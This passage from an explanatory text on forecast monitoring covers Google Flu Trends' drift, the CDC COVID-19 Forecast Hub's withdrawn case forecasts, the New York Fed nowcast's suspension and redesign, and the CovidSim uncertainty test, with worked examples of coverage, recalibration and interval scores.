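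Seasonal search terms don't easily explain Google Flu Trends' errors from 2011 to 2013. The replacement model used about 160 terms, searches about flu symptoms made up 69% of its search volume, and the 2012–13 flu season came in winter.

To explain that season's error, Copeland and colleagues at Google proposed that heavy news coverage of flu had prompted healthy people to search for it, a risk Ginsberg and colleagues had foreseen in 2009. Their one direct observation was that searches for one of the model's terms rose immediately when The New York Times printed it in 2008. Google's software removed sudden spikes, which usually lasted three to seven days, but it wasn't designed for a surge that lasted all season.

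Lazer and colleagues doubt that news was the main cause. In the first week of 2012, before the heavy coverage, the estimate was already about 65% too high. Because there was little flu at the time, the error was only 1.1 percentage points and attracted less attention. They also note that the 2009 model had still worked during the scares over bird flu in 2005–06 and swine flu in 2009. This argument is weaker, because Google had fitted the model to data from the bird flu scare and the first months of the swine flu scare.

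"The Parable of Google Flu" argues that changes to Google's search service probably contributed to the model's errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone looking up flu to search for treatments as well. In February 2012 it reported that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever". Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. The dates fit reasonably well, although the second change came too late to explain the error in January 2012. The evidence is circumstantial because nobody outside Google could rerun the same weeks with the old search page.

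Judging by Google's own figures, news was probably not the whole explanation. When its engineers refitted the same kind of model on data from 2003 to 2012, the estimate for the worst week fell from 10.56% to 8.21%. That removed about two fifths of the error without any adjustment for news. Slow drift since 2009, whatever its cause, probably accounts for much of that two fifths.

### Drift that outsiders cannot see

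Suppose a million searches in one week include 20,000 about flu, and 2% of doctor visits are for flu-like illness. Google then adds a list of suggested searches, and people who used to make two flu searches now make three. The next week has about 30,000 flu searches, so a model with a = 1 estimates about 3%, although no more people are ill. In the earlier notation, P(y|X) has changed, because the same share of searches now corresponds to fewer doctor visits.

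A health agency would see flu searches rise by half, as they might in a real outbreak. It would not know which users had seen the new suggestions or how many searches the suggestions had prompted. Google could have measured the suggestions' effect by showing the old and new pages to similar groups of users and comparing their flu searches, but an outsider could only wait for the official figures.

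Google also kept the search terms secret. It had some reason to, because publicity had already distorted one of them, and anyone who knew the full list could have tried to move the estimates by searching for those terms, a form of input manipulation. But the secrecy prevented outsiders from checking which terms had drifted. The published archive was also unreliable. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates held those of the 2008 model, which they could confirm only from an old copy of the website.

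### Comparing the model with old official data

A simple test would have exposed the problem without any knowledge of the search engine. The test compares the model with a projection based only on official figures already published, here called the lagged-data baseline. Lazer and colleagues published such a comparison in March 2014. Their baseline used CDC figures at least two weeks old and the usual seasonal pattern. On weeks not used to fit the baseline, its average error was 0.311 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old CDC data gave a better estimate of current flu than Google Flu Trends did.

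The searches still contained useful information. When the researchers combined Google's estimates with the CDC data and corrected for Google's recent errors, the average error fell to 0.232 points. This correction is a form of recalibration, which means adjusting a model's output to match recent outcomes.

One step of recalibration might go as follows, with invented numbers. The CDC has just published a figure of 3.0% for two weeks ago, when Google's estimate was 4.5%, so Google was 1.5 points too high. Past data show that, on average, 80% of an error remains two weeks later. Google's estimate for this week is 6.0%, so the corrected one is

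6.0 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 4.8%.

If the official figure turns out to be 4.6%, recalibration will have cut the error from 1.4 percentage points to 0.2. Repeating the last official figure, 3.0%, would have given an error of 1.6 points. The correction works only if errors persist, as Google's did. If short-lived news coverage had caused the earlier 1.5-point error and Google's current estimate of 4.6% were accurate, the same correction would lower it to 3.4%.

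Tracking whether each week's estimate was too high or too low would also have given a warning. Estimates were too high in all but eight of the 108 weeks, so at least 12 in a row must have been too high at some point. If high and low estimates were equally likely and independent from week to week, the chance that any given 12 consecutive estimates were all too high would be 1 in 4,096. But persistent errors make long runs more common, so the false-alarm rate of an alarm based on such a run would need to be measured on earlier seasons.

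This evidence is retrospective, but two earlier checks make hindsight less of a concern. In 2010, researchers found that Google Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a fairly simple projection from CDC data. That result didn't predict the later overestimates, but it gave officials a reason not to rely on the system alone. *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013) plotted Google's estimates against the CDC's figures up to 26 January 2013 and showed a gap of 6.3 points for the week ending 19 January. An outsider could therefore detect the error within about a week using public data, though by then the estimates had been far too high since at least December.

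### Google's repairs and the end of public estimates

Cook and colleagues wrote in 2011 that Google updated the model every year, but Copeland and colleagues later reported only one update, in 2009. Google's engineers had kept the 2009 version because it did well in the following seasons. For 2013–14, they announced two changes. The first reduced the influence of searches during heavy news coverage. The second used a regression method to give each search term its own weight. The old model had added the terms together, so a surge in one popular search could raise the whole estimate.

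Lazer and colleagues found that the new estimates were better but still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, with a peak about 30% above the CDC's. Their average error was 0.211 points, against 0.233 for the lagged-data baseline, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Combining the new estimates with the lagged data and correcting for recent errors reduced the average error to 0.085. One season of national data was too little to show that this improvement was statistically significant, but the combined model did significantly better across the country's ten health regions.

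Google then adopted much the same remedy. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, announced a US model that would use CDC data throughout the season, whereas earlier versions had used them only for training. The model ran publicly for one season. In August 2015, Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* announced that the company would stop maintaining its website and give the search data to the CDC, Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. Google told MobiHealthNews that the decision did not reflect a lack of confidence in the data's accuracy (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*).

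### Whether later models passed the same test

ARGO was designed to cope with drift. Each week it is refitted on the previous two years of data, with up to 100 search terms and the past 52 weeks of CDC figures as inputs. The fitting method sets the weight of unhelpful inputs to zero, and on average it kept only 14 search terms.

Yang and colleagues backtested it against several alternatives. The table uses only the CDC figures available at the time, before later corrections. Each number is a model's root-mean-square error divided by the error from repeating the previous week's CDC figure, so a number below 1 means the model beat that baseline.

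| Season | Google Flu Trends | Projection from CDC data | Google and CDC data combined | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| 2011–12 | 1.88 | 1.14 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| 2012–13 | 4.39 | 1.09 | 1.17 | 0.62 |
| 2013–14 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.30 |
| 2014–15 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

ARGO beat the baseline in every season, and Google's last model did so in its only season. But in 2012–13, combining the two sources gave a worse result than repeating the previous week's figure. Unlike Lazer and colleagues' version, this one did not include Google's recent errors, which may be why it performed badly during the surge in searches.

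As in the river example, a backtest on the CDC's final, corrected figures would be misleading. It would make Google's error in 2011–12 look three times as large as the baseline's, instead of 1.9 times, because the baseline benefits from the later corrections.

The researchers also tested how ARGO handles revisions to its search data. Google revises past figures in Google Trends, the public source of search volumes, as it updates its methods. The researchers downloaded data for the same search terms on 25 days in April 2015 and ran ARGO on each version. Its error varied less than half as much as that of an earlier search-based model, partly because ARGO also relies on CDC data. The test did not cover redesigns that change what people search for.

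ARGO still made errors when conditions changed suddenly. It underestimated flu at the start of the 2009 pandemic, though its estimates recovered the following week, and it missed the peak in 2012–13. The results are also all from backtests up to July 2015, run by researchers who designed the model after both of Google's failures. These results are good evidence that search data can improve on official figures when a model is continually retrained on both, but only live use could show whether that advantage would last through the next change to the search engine.

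## Two official forecasts withdrawn during the pandemic

Google kept its flu estimates online through two seasons of large errors. In 2021, by contrast, the CDC withdrew its forecasts of COVID-19 cases, and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suspended its weekly estimate of economic growth. Both institutions had been monitoring their forecasts while publishing them.

### Merging dozens of COVID-19 forecasts

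The CDC and a research group at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Universities, companies and independent modellers sent it weekly forecasts of cases, deaths and, later, hospital admissions. The hub's staff merged them into one forecast, which CDC staff checked and put on the agency's website. In the last week of December 2021, teams submitted 44 models and the hub combined 30 of them, according to that week's report from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub (2021).

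For cases, each team supplied seven quantiles for each place and week. The team gave the true count a 2.5% chance of falling below the lowest quantile and a 97.5% chance of falling below the highest, so these two bounded a 95% interval. The hub took the median of all the models at each quantile. If three models give intervals of 8,000–12,000, 9,000–15,000 and 10,000–30,000 cases, the merged interval is 9,000–15,000. Averaging, which the hub used until July 2020, would give 9,000–19,000.

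The median's drawback is that it also discards a lone model that correctly predicts a surge. In a post by the hub's leaders, Reich, Tibshirani and colleagues (2021) write that one such model used data on new variants and predicted several upswings fairly well. It then often predicted far too many cases near the peak, so following it alone would have been risky too.

### How to measure coverage

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast interval:

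coverage = outcomes inside the interval ÷ number of forecasts

If the counts in 40 of 50 states fall inside their 95% intervals, coverage that week is 80%. Over many weeks, coverage should average close to 95%.

One week of low coverage is weak evidence, because cases in different states tend to rise and fall together. If they did so exactly, even a perfect forecaster would have 0% coverage in one week out of 20. Four such weeks in a row would have a probability of 0.05⁴, or 1 in 160,000, if the weeks were independent. The weeks aren't fully independent, since successive forecasts share much of their data, but a long run of low coverage is still strong evidence that the intervals are too narrow.

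A forecaster could achieve perfect coverage by always predicting between zero and a billion cases. The hub therefore also used the weighted interval score, which penalises width. For a 95% interval, the penalty is

0.025 × width + distance by which the outcome falls outside.

Lower scores are better. The interval 9,000–15,000 scores 150 if the outcome is inside it and 5,150 if the outcome is 20,000, while the interval 0–100,000 scores 2,500 in both cases. The full score combines several intervals with the error of the middle estimate. The hub compared its scores with those of a baseline that repeated the latest weekly count, with a spread based on past changes.

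### What happened when cases turned

Coverage looked tolerable for short forecasts when averaged over the hub's first year and a half. Reich and colleagues found that one-week-ahead coverage was between 89 and 92% for cases, admissions and deaths. Coverage for cases fell below 80% at three and four weeks, while coverage for deaths was still 88% at four weeks.

The averages obscured long periods when the forecasts failed. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts for the hub and the CDC. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, coverage across states and territories was below 50% even for forecasts one week ahead. It fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron variants spread in 2021.

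The hub also missed declines. In mid-January 2021, the CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) predicted 1.3 to 2.4 million new cases for the week ending 6 February and described the trend as stable or uncertain in every state and territory. Cases then fell steeply. Lopez and colleagues found that the predicted ranges in that month's national forecasts included the actual outcome only for forecasts one week ahead.

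Most teams predicted too few cases while a wave was growing and too many while it was shrinking. The relation between recent and future figures had changed, as it had for French electricity demand in lockdown. Only three of the 26 models in the evaluation assumed that people's behaviour would change during the forecast period. Just seven of 22 teams beat the baseline on state forecasts. The best performer, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% nationally, by state and by county, but its team stopped submitting in June 2021, so it was not tested against Delta or Omicron.

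Falsified or corrected records don't seem to explain the failures. Lopez and colleagues repeated their analysis without the weeks in which states had revised their counts, then without the weeks containing outliers, and the results hardly changed.

### From shorter forecasts to none

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | The CDC first posts the merged case forecasts |
| November 2020 | Coverage falls below 50%, even one week ahead |
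| 6 September 2021 | The hub cuts its official case forecasts from four weeks to two |
| 27 September 2021 | The hub cuts case forecasts to one week and admission forecasts to 14 days |
| December 2021 | The CDC stops posting case forecasts |
| February 2023 | The hub stops making case forecasts |

The hub made the September cuts because its forecasts repeatedly had low coverage and, in some weeks, did worse than the baseline. It had set no criterion in advance. After looking at the results, its leaders settled on an informal rule that coverage of a published forecast should not stay below 50% for more than three consecutive weeks. Almost all the forecasts they dropped had broken this rule.

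The hub chose its rule after seeing the failures, so the rule could be criticized as hindsight, but Omicron soon tested it on new data. Lopez and colleagues found that in the last set of forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, most places' case counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon from one to four weeks. The hub had therefore been right to drop its longer forecasts three months earlier. This is about as close to prospective evidence as live monitoring has come in public forecasting. The rule was also too lenient, because the one-week forecasts it had kept failed as well. The hub's decision did not bind the CDC, which used its own changing criteria and could still publish forecasts up to four weeks ahead.

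The CDC stopped summarising case forecasts because recent ones had shown "low reliability", and said it would not resume until it saw sustained improvement, according to a January 2022 page reproduced in HHS's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2022). It never resumed them. The CDC's archive gives February 2022 as the end date (CDC (2026)), probably because the pause became permanent then.

About 13 months passed between the first collapse in coverage and the CDC's withdrawal. The hub published regular evaluations and Carnegie Mellon University ran a public dashboard of the scores, so the delay was not caused by a lack of monitoring. One difficulty was that the forecasts recovered between waves. Reich and colleagues warn that forecasts three or four weeks ahead can look accurate for months and then fail for a sustained period, so they wanted to see good results through both the rise and the fall of another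 wave before restoring any.

### Why forecasts of deaths and admissions continued

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases are an early indicator of deaths several weeks later, and there is no equally good early indicator for cases. Reich and colleagues found that the hub's death forecasts scored 33% better than the baseline one week ahead and 47% better four weeks ahead, while the case forecasts' advantage over the baseline shrank at longer horizons. The CDC published death forecasts until March 2023 and admission forecasts until May 2024 (CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling*).

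The agency was not entirely consistent. In January 2022 it also warned that its forecasts of total national deaths had low reliability but kept publishing them, according to The Christian Post's *Up to 88K COVID-19 deaths, 1 million hospitalizations possible*. Forecasts of hospital admissions could be too vague for a hospital manager to decide whether to open or close wards. In February, the CDC predicted between 900 and 11,600 admissions a day for 11 March. The latest weekly average at the time was 8,642 (Becker's Hospital Review's *3 COVID-19 forecasts to know this week*).

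Users who still wanted a case forecast could find one on the hub's website. The hub's report of 28 December 2021 predicted 1.06 to 2.03 million cases for the week ending 1 January. Another group of modellers working with the CDC, the Scenario Modeling Hub, published longer projections under four sets of assumptions about Omicron. On 4 January 2022 it projected a sharp, fast wave, with cases and admissions peaking by the end of the month in most of its models (Becker's Hospital Review's *Omicron surge may peak in January, models predict*). By mid-February admissions were falling by more than a quarter each week, which fits that projection.

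### A weekly estimate of economic growth

The New York Fed faced a similar problem, though with less danger to life. The US government publishes its first, or "advance", estimate of growth in gross domestic product (GDP) about a month after each quarter ends. From April 2016, the bank's economists provided an earlier estimate with the Staff Nowcast, which was updated weekly and covered growth in the current quarter. It was a research product, and the bank stated that it was not an official forecast (SWFI's *FRBNY Suspends Nowcast Reporting Due to Volatility in Data*).

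Almuzara, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0*, explain how the model works. It uses more than 30 monthly and quarterly series, such as employment, retail sales and business surveys. It treats each one as a mixture of a few shared influences, called factors, and movements of its own:

series = its average + loadings × factors + its own noise

A loading measures how strongly a series follows a factor. The most important factor affects every series and roughly tracks the state of the whole economy.

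Before each release, the model predicts the figure. The gap between the published and predicted figures is called the "news", and it changes the growth estimate by

weight × (published figure − predicted figure).

Suppose the model expects retail sales to rise by 0.5%, but they fall by 0.5%. If the weight on retail sales is 0.2, the estimate of GDP growth drops by 0.2 percentage points. Series that closely follow the shared factors get larger weights than noisy ones.

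### The extreme figures of 2020

US employment fell by about 20 million in April 2020. Under the formula above, news 100 times the usual size moves the estimate 100 times as far as usual, unless the weight changes.

Extreme figures can also distort the weights when the economists refit the model. The old version used the latest 15 years of data, or 180 months. If a series normally moves by 1 unit a month but once moves by 50, the extreme month contributes 2,500 to the sum of squared movements, and the other 179 months together contribute 179. That one month then accounts for 93% of the variation used to estimate how the series move together, and it stays in the data for 15 years.

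The bank suspended the nowcast on 3 September 2021, about 18 months after the pandemic reached the US economy. In its notice, quoted in investingLive's *New York Fed suspends GDP Nowcast model* (2021), the bank blamed uncertainty and volatile data but gave no error figure and no threshold that the model had crossed. investingLive guessed that the next estimate would have been much lower than the previous week's 3.8%.

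That last published estimate was off by 1.8 points, as the government's advance estimate for the quarter was 2.0%. The error was only slightly larger than usual for the old model. Before the pandemic, its root-mean-square error two months ahead of the release had been √2.2, or about 1.5 points. The bank's economists seem to have acted more because of problems inside the model than because of a run of visible errors. They had already stopped updating another set of estimates, of the natural rate of interest, on 30 November 2020 because of extreme movements in GDP (New York Fed (2023)).

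Users had other sources. The Atlanta Fed publishes a rival estimate, GDPNow, and the New York Fed had run a Weekly Economic Index, built from daily and weekly data, since March 2020. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics, describes the index.

### What the redesign changed

The relaunched model of September 2023 can treat some months and some series as noisier than others. If one series produces several large surprises, the model raises its estimate of that series' own noise. If related series produce them together, it raises its estimate of the shared factor's volatility. It can also treat a single surprise as an outlier and multiply its expected size by a factor of 2 to 5.

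The effect resembles the weighting of a thermometer against a short-range weather forecast. In a simplified version with one factor and one series,

weight = factor variance ÷ (factor variance + noise variance).

If both variances are 1, the weight is 0.5, and a surprise of 10 moves the factor by 5. If the model marks the surprise as an outlier in the series' own noise and multiplies that noise by 5, the noise variance becomes 25. The weight falls to 1/26, and the same surprise moves the factor by only 0.4.

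Almuzara and colleagues also added a "COVID" factor that operates only from March to September 2020, so that the movements of those months do not affect how the model represents ordinary recessions. This flexibility let them fit the model to all the data since 1985. The new version also includes probability bands, which should contain the official figure 50% and 68% of the time.

### Testing the new model on data vintages

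Statistical agencies revise their figures for months or years. A data vintage is the set of figures available on a given date. Growth in the last quarter of 2008 was −3.8% in the first vintage and −6.3% two estimates later.

Almuzara and colleagues rebuilt the nowcast week by week from the second quarter of 2006, refitting the model once a quarter. They used only the data as published by each Friday, to avoid testing on figures that were corrected later. The table shows the mean squared error of the last estimate before each advance GDP release.

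| Period | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 to 2019 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| October 2020 to March 2023 | Not published | 7.7 |

The new model's root-mean-square error rose from about 1.1 percentage points before the pandemic to 2.8 after it, even with the two most extreme quarters of 2020 left out. For the first quarter of 2022 it estimated growth of 4.1%, but the official figure was −1.4%. A fixed guess of 2.5% every quarter would have had a mean squared error of 8.2 over the same ten quarters, barely worse than the model's 7.7. Ten quarters are too few to judge a model by, but they give little sign that the redesign restored the old accuracy. Because the figure for the old model is missing, it is also impossible to say how much the redesign helped.

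In the reconstruction of spring 2020, the estimate of second-quarter growth fell to −143.1% in early May, after the employment figures came out. These are annual rates, meaning the growth that would result if the quarter's change continued for a year, so −100% would already mean that output had fallen to zero. A simple range check would have rejected the number. The estimate recovered to −36.6% by the end, reasonably close to the official −32.9%.

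The probability bands cast doubt on the claim in Liberty Street Economics that this episode shows the model's flexibility. The final 68% band was only 2.8 points wide, so if it was centred on the estimate, it ran from about −38 to −35% and missed the official figure. The next quarter's band also missed, as the final estimate was 24.9% and the official figure was 33.1%. The technical paper scores the central estimates but does not report how often outcomes fell within the bands, the measure that had revealed the problem with the hub's forecasts.

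The design also relies on hindsight. The vintages keep later data out of the test, but the economists built the model after the pandemic, and the reconstruction switches on the COVID factor on 1 April 2020. No one could have known then that the model would need such a factor until September. Almuzara and colleagues acknowledge that their methods are newer than most of the period and call the results "historical reconstructions". A harder test would run the 2020 vintages without the COVID factor, because the model would have no factor designed for the next unfamiliar shock when it began.

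### Whether a bad forecast is worse than none

One objection to withdrawal is that it takes guidance away when people most want it. The CDC dropped its case forecasts while Omicron was spreading faster than any earlier variant. CDC's *Behind the Model* reports that officials had used such forecasts to decide when to impose restrictions and how strict to make them. The hub's merged forecast still beat the baseline on average, in both growing and shrinking waves, so an official who lost it and assumed that next week would be like this week would usually have been worse off.

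An overconfident forecast can lead to a worse decision than an admission of ignorance. Suppose a health department has enough tests to meet demand at the top of the forecast's 95% interval. If the interval is sound, the chance of needing more is 2.5%. With the costs in the flood example, acting is worthwhile only when that chance is above 20%, so the department should do nothing. But if coverage has dropped to 50% and nearly all the misses are on the high side, as tends to happen in a growing wave, the real chance is close to 50% and the department should order more tests.

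The reply is convincing about the intervals but less convincing about the central estimates, which may still be better than a guess. It also assumes that users take the intervals at face value and would be more careful without them. None of the evaluations measured what officials decided with or without the forecasts, so the dispute over decision loss is unresolved.

The hub could have widened its intervals in line with past errors instead of withdrawing its forecasts, though Reich and colleagues feared that the intervals would become too wide to be useful. Australia's forecasters had similar trouble with turning points and tended to predict peaks that were too high. But in the examples in *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response*, the real peaks stayed inside the intervals, some of which were extremely broad. The CDC still publishes its flu forecasts,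 although *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* reports that they covered only 78% of outcomes four weeks ahead in 2022–23.

Suspending the nowcast is easier to justify, because other estimates of the same quantity were available and the official figure was never more than a few months away.

### No comparable shock since

The CDC now runs the Forecast Hub itself and forecasts hospital admissions and emergency visits instead of cases. Hospitals can act on an admissions forecast, for example by postponing operations. Emergency visits tend to rise a week or two before admissions, which gives forecasters some of the early warning they lacked for cases. In mid-October 2026, the agency combined 13 admission forecasts from 12 groups and predicted 2,500 to 5,800 admissions for the week ending 24 October (CDC, *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts*, 2026). It still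 warns that the forecasts may miss rapid changes.

These forecasts have not been tested on anything like Omicron, when the hub was predicting up to 20,800 admissions a *day*. According to Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon, the teams' 95% intervals tended to be too narrow even in the 2024–25 COVID-19 season, which was muted in many states. Delphi leaves the 2020–21 and 2021–22 seasons out of its own models' training data because it considers them too unusual. Excluding them may improve forecasts of ordinary winters, but it removes the only examples of the event that made the earlier forecasts fail. In 2025–26, the combined peak of COVID-19, flu and RSV, another respiratory virus, was within the range CDC had expected (*2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*).

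The redesigned nowcast faced a different disruption in the US government shutdown of autumn 2025, when statisticians could not collect October's consumer prices or the survey behind the unemployment rate. In *Phantom Figures*, O'Trakoun (2025) calls these gaps historically unprecedented. The New York Fed still published an estimate on 31 October (Fox Business' *Government shutdown blocks key GDP data release*). Its model can fill in missing figures from the remaining series, so the shutdown tested whether it could run on less data. The 2020 failure, by contrast, came from data that arrived on time but were far outside anything in the record.

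## Epidemic simulations tested with uncertain parameters and false reports

The CDC and the New York Fed could compare each forecast with an official figure within weeks or months, but epidemic simulations often can't be checked this way. Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, explained why to the UK's public inquiry into COVID-19 in *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson* (2023). A forecast, he wrote, answers a "what will" question, such as how many cases there will be next week. A simulation of policies answers a "what if" question, such as how many patients would need intensive care if new restrictions began next month. A government that compares five policies can observe the result of at most one, and it rarely adopts even that one exactly as modelled. The US hub could check its forecasts by counting how often real case numbers fell inside its intervals, which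 is impossible for a policy that was never adopted.

Modellers therefore rely on indirect checks, such as comparing models that separate teams have built. The British government's modelling committee always asked at least two groups, and usually three or more, to study a question. Agreement between models is reassuring, but comparing them can't uncover something they all leave out. None of the models the committee used up to 23 March 2020 explicitly included care homes or infection within hospitals.

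### CovidSim and the decisions of March 2020

CovidSim is a simulation that Imperial adapted from an influenza model. It divides a map of Great Britain into 1 km squares and fills them with simulated people, using census data on age, household size and workplaces. Infected people can infect others at home, at school, at work or in the wider community, and some later need a hospital bed or intensive care, or die. To test a policy, the modellers reduce the contacts it would affect and run the simulation again.

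Some of the settings were informed guesses. For a paper that government advisers discussed on 3 March, Ferguson needed to know how much closing pubs, restaurants, stadiums and similar venues would help. He estimated that people spent 5.3% of their time outside home, school and work in such places, and assumed that the risk of infection there was three times as high as elsewhere:

3 × 5.3% ≈ 16% of transmission outside home, school and work.

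If the risk were only twice as high, the result would be about 11%. A later Public Health England analysis gave some support to the 16% figure, but in early March there was little to check it against.

Imperial completed its best-known study, Report 9, on 15 March. It compared mitigation, which slows an epidemic and lowers its peak, with suppression, which makes infections fall. The simulation helped convince British and US politicians to introduce lockdowns, according to Nature's *What COVID forecasters can learn from climate models* (2020). Another influence in Britain was a meeting on 13 March, where Ferguson asked representatives of the National Health Service whether hospitals could cope under any of the mitigation scenarios, and they said no.

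### From 940 parameters to 19

The Royal Society, the UK's science academy, commissioned a team led by Peter Coveney of University College London to test CovidSim. The team, which included Wouter Edeling of the Dutch research institute CWI, kept the model's structure fixed and measured how much its predictions changed when its inputs were slightly wrong.

The team counted 940 parameters, but removed most of them by judgement instead of calculation. Some, such as the vaccination settings, played no part in these simulations. In an interview with Highfield in *Coronavirus*, Ferguson said that up to 800 describe matters such as the population, household sizes and hospital demand, and that only six or seven are at the core of the model when there are no interventions. CWI's *Multiple simulations best for Covid-19 predictions* reports that, after discussions with Imperial, the team chose 60 parameters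 to vary. In three exploratory rounds, 19 of these had enough effect on the output to go into the final test. These 19 are therefore the most influential of the 60, but not necessarily of all 940.

Even 19 parameters are too many to test in every combination. Three values of each would require 3¹⁹, or about 1.2 billion, runs. The team used an adaptive method instead:

1. It ran CovidSim with every parameter at a central value.
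2. It tried new values of each parameter and compared the results with the predictions of a simple formula fitted to the earlier runs.
3. It added more values where the formula had done worst, refitted the formula and repeated the process.

This took 3,000 runs for each of two scenarios. The method tests parameters together only after each has shown some effect alone, so it could miss parameters that matter only in combination.

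Three parameters accounted for between half and two-thirds of the variation in predicted deaths. One was the latent period, which is the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The other two, the effectiveness of social distancing and the delay before an infected person isolates, describe how people respond to a policy rather than the virus.

### Threefold amplification

To compare uncertainty in the inputs with uncertainty in the output, the team used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. Its measure of amplification was

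coefficient of variation of predicted deaths ÷ average coefficient of variation of the inputs.

Both scenarios combined school and university closures, isolation of cases, quarantine of their households and social distancing. Closures and distancing began when weekly intensive-care cases rose above one threshold and stopped when cases fell below another. R0 is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune and no measures are in force.

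| Scenario | R0 | Thresholds, on and off | Input variation | Output variation | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 2.4 | 60 and 15 | 0.195 | 0.610 | 3.1 |
| Looser | 2.6 | 400 and 300 | 0.195 | 0.387 | 2.0 |

The widely reported amplification of 300% therefore means a factor of three, and it applies to only one of the scenarios. CWI describes adjustments of up to 20%, but some of the final input ranges must have been wider, because the average input variation would have been only about 0.115 if every parameter had varied evenly within 20% of its central value.

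Real epidemics amplify small differences, so a simulation that does the same is not necessarily faulty. Suppose infections grow by a factor of e^(rt), where r is the daily growth rate and t is the number of days. With r = 0.20, infections multiply by 403 in 30 days. If r is 10% higher, they multiply by 735, which is 82% more, and if r is 10% lower, they multiply by 221, which is 45% less. The average of the high and low results is 478, compared with 403 for the central value, so a single run with central values tends to underestimate the average.

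Similarly, Report 9 had used CovidSim to predict 8,700 deaths under the stricter scenario, but the team's runs averaged around 15,000, according to Nature. Some combinations of parameters gave more than 40,000.

### What the test implied for the choice of policy

The test didn't weaken the case for a lockdown over doing nothing. Ferguson explains that in an unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 2.5 or higher, at least 80% of the population would catch the virus, whichever epidemic model the government used. If 0.9 to 1% of infected people died, about 500,000 people would die in the UK. Even the 40,000 deaths at the high end of the lockdown results are less than a tenth of that. The ranking of policies depended far more on the death rate, since a rate of 0.1% would have meant about 50,000 deaths and made mitigation a more realistic option.

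The test is less informative about policies that are more similar. The two scenarios differed in R0 as well as in their thresholds, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the thresholds. A test of the ranking would run each policy with the same sets of parameters. Suppose policy A leads to 10,000 deaths with one set and 30,000 with another, while B leads to 20,000 and 50,000. The ranges overlap, but A is better both times. The better policy can therefore be clear even when the number of deaths is very uncertain, but a decision-maker who saw only the two ranges might not realise it.

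Neither scenario's range matched the British death count well, mainly because the simulated epidemic took off too late. Ferguson told Highfield that in the week after Report 9, hospital surveillance, which was just starting, showed that the epidemic was more advanced than anyone had thought. According to Nature, the real lockdown also began a week later than any of the model results assumed. Infections were doubling every three or four days, so a week's delay multiplied them by between 2^(7/4) and 2^(7/3), or 3.4 to 5 times. This was a larger effect than that of varying the parameters, which doubled average deaths. The team's 19 ranges didn't include an error in the date, so even a wide range of results didn't account for it.

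When researchers at the University of Edinburgh set CovidSim to the known state of the epidemic in March, its predictions matched the real deaths reasonably well. This is evidence that the model's structure was adequate for predicting deaths, though the researchers already knew the outcome.

### The modellers' reply

Ferguson accepted most of Coveney's points about giving a range of probable outcomes, but told Nature that "we just weren't in a position to do that in March". He also said the lopsided spread of results was no surprise, because a lockdown interrupts exponential growth. CovidSim was slow to run, and Imperial later relied more on a simpler model, SirCovid, which tracks groups of people instead of individuals. Ferguson writes that by the end of 2020 his colleagues were refitting SirCovid every week to deaths, cases, hospital data and infection surveys, with ranges of values for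 the uncertain parameters.

The British committee also combined the results of several teams' models. Coveney objected that this was not a proper ensemble, because each team should first measure the uncertainty of its own model. The objection is reasonable, since three models that each give one overconfident answer can agree and still be wrong. But a team that could refit its model several times a week would have corrected the date of the epidemic sooner than a team that thoroughly studied an out-of-date model.

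Neither side thought the test showed the government should have ignored the simulation. Edeling and Crommelin, two members of the Dutch group, write that CovidSim gave valuable insight into the need to combine several interventions. Coveney suggested that a more accurate prediction might have prompted faster action, but Rowland Kao, an epidemiologist at the University of Edinburgh, pointed out that the government does not base its decisions on a single model.

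Testing a model's parameters also doesn't catch errors introduced after the model has run. Highfield reports that in October 2020 a spreadsheet bug inflated the upper end of the British projections while civil servants were preparing them for a Downing Street briefing, though the corrected figures were still grim.

### False reports as a signalling game

Coveney's team tested uncertainty that involved no deception, but health authorities also use surveys about masks and vaccination, in which people may lie to keep a job or avoid a fine. *Adversarial Data Modeling in Epidemiology* (Su, Das and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a signalling game, in which one side knows something and chooses what to tell the other, which then has to act.

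In the game, each person is either vaccinated or not and either masks or does not, which makes four types. Each person reports one of these types, truthfully or not. A person gains 1 unit by falsely claiming to be vaccinated and 0.5 by falsely claiming to mask. These gains shrink as the epidemic grows, because everyone loses work and income in an outbreak. They are multiplied by e^(−0.5R), where R is the average number of people each infected person currently infects, so a lie about masking gains about 0.30 when R is 1 and 0.18 when R is 2. People also lose something if the authority misunderstands how the population behaves.

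Reporting can follow one of three patterns: everyone tells the truth (a separating equilibrium), everyone who isn't complying claims to be (a pooling equilibrium), or some people lie while others don't (partial pooling).

Masks show most simply what lying does. If nobody is vaccinated, the formula that Su and colleagues use for R reduces to

R = R0 × (1 − share of people masking).

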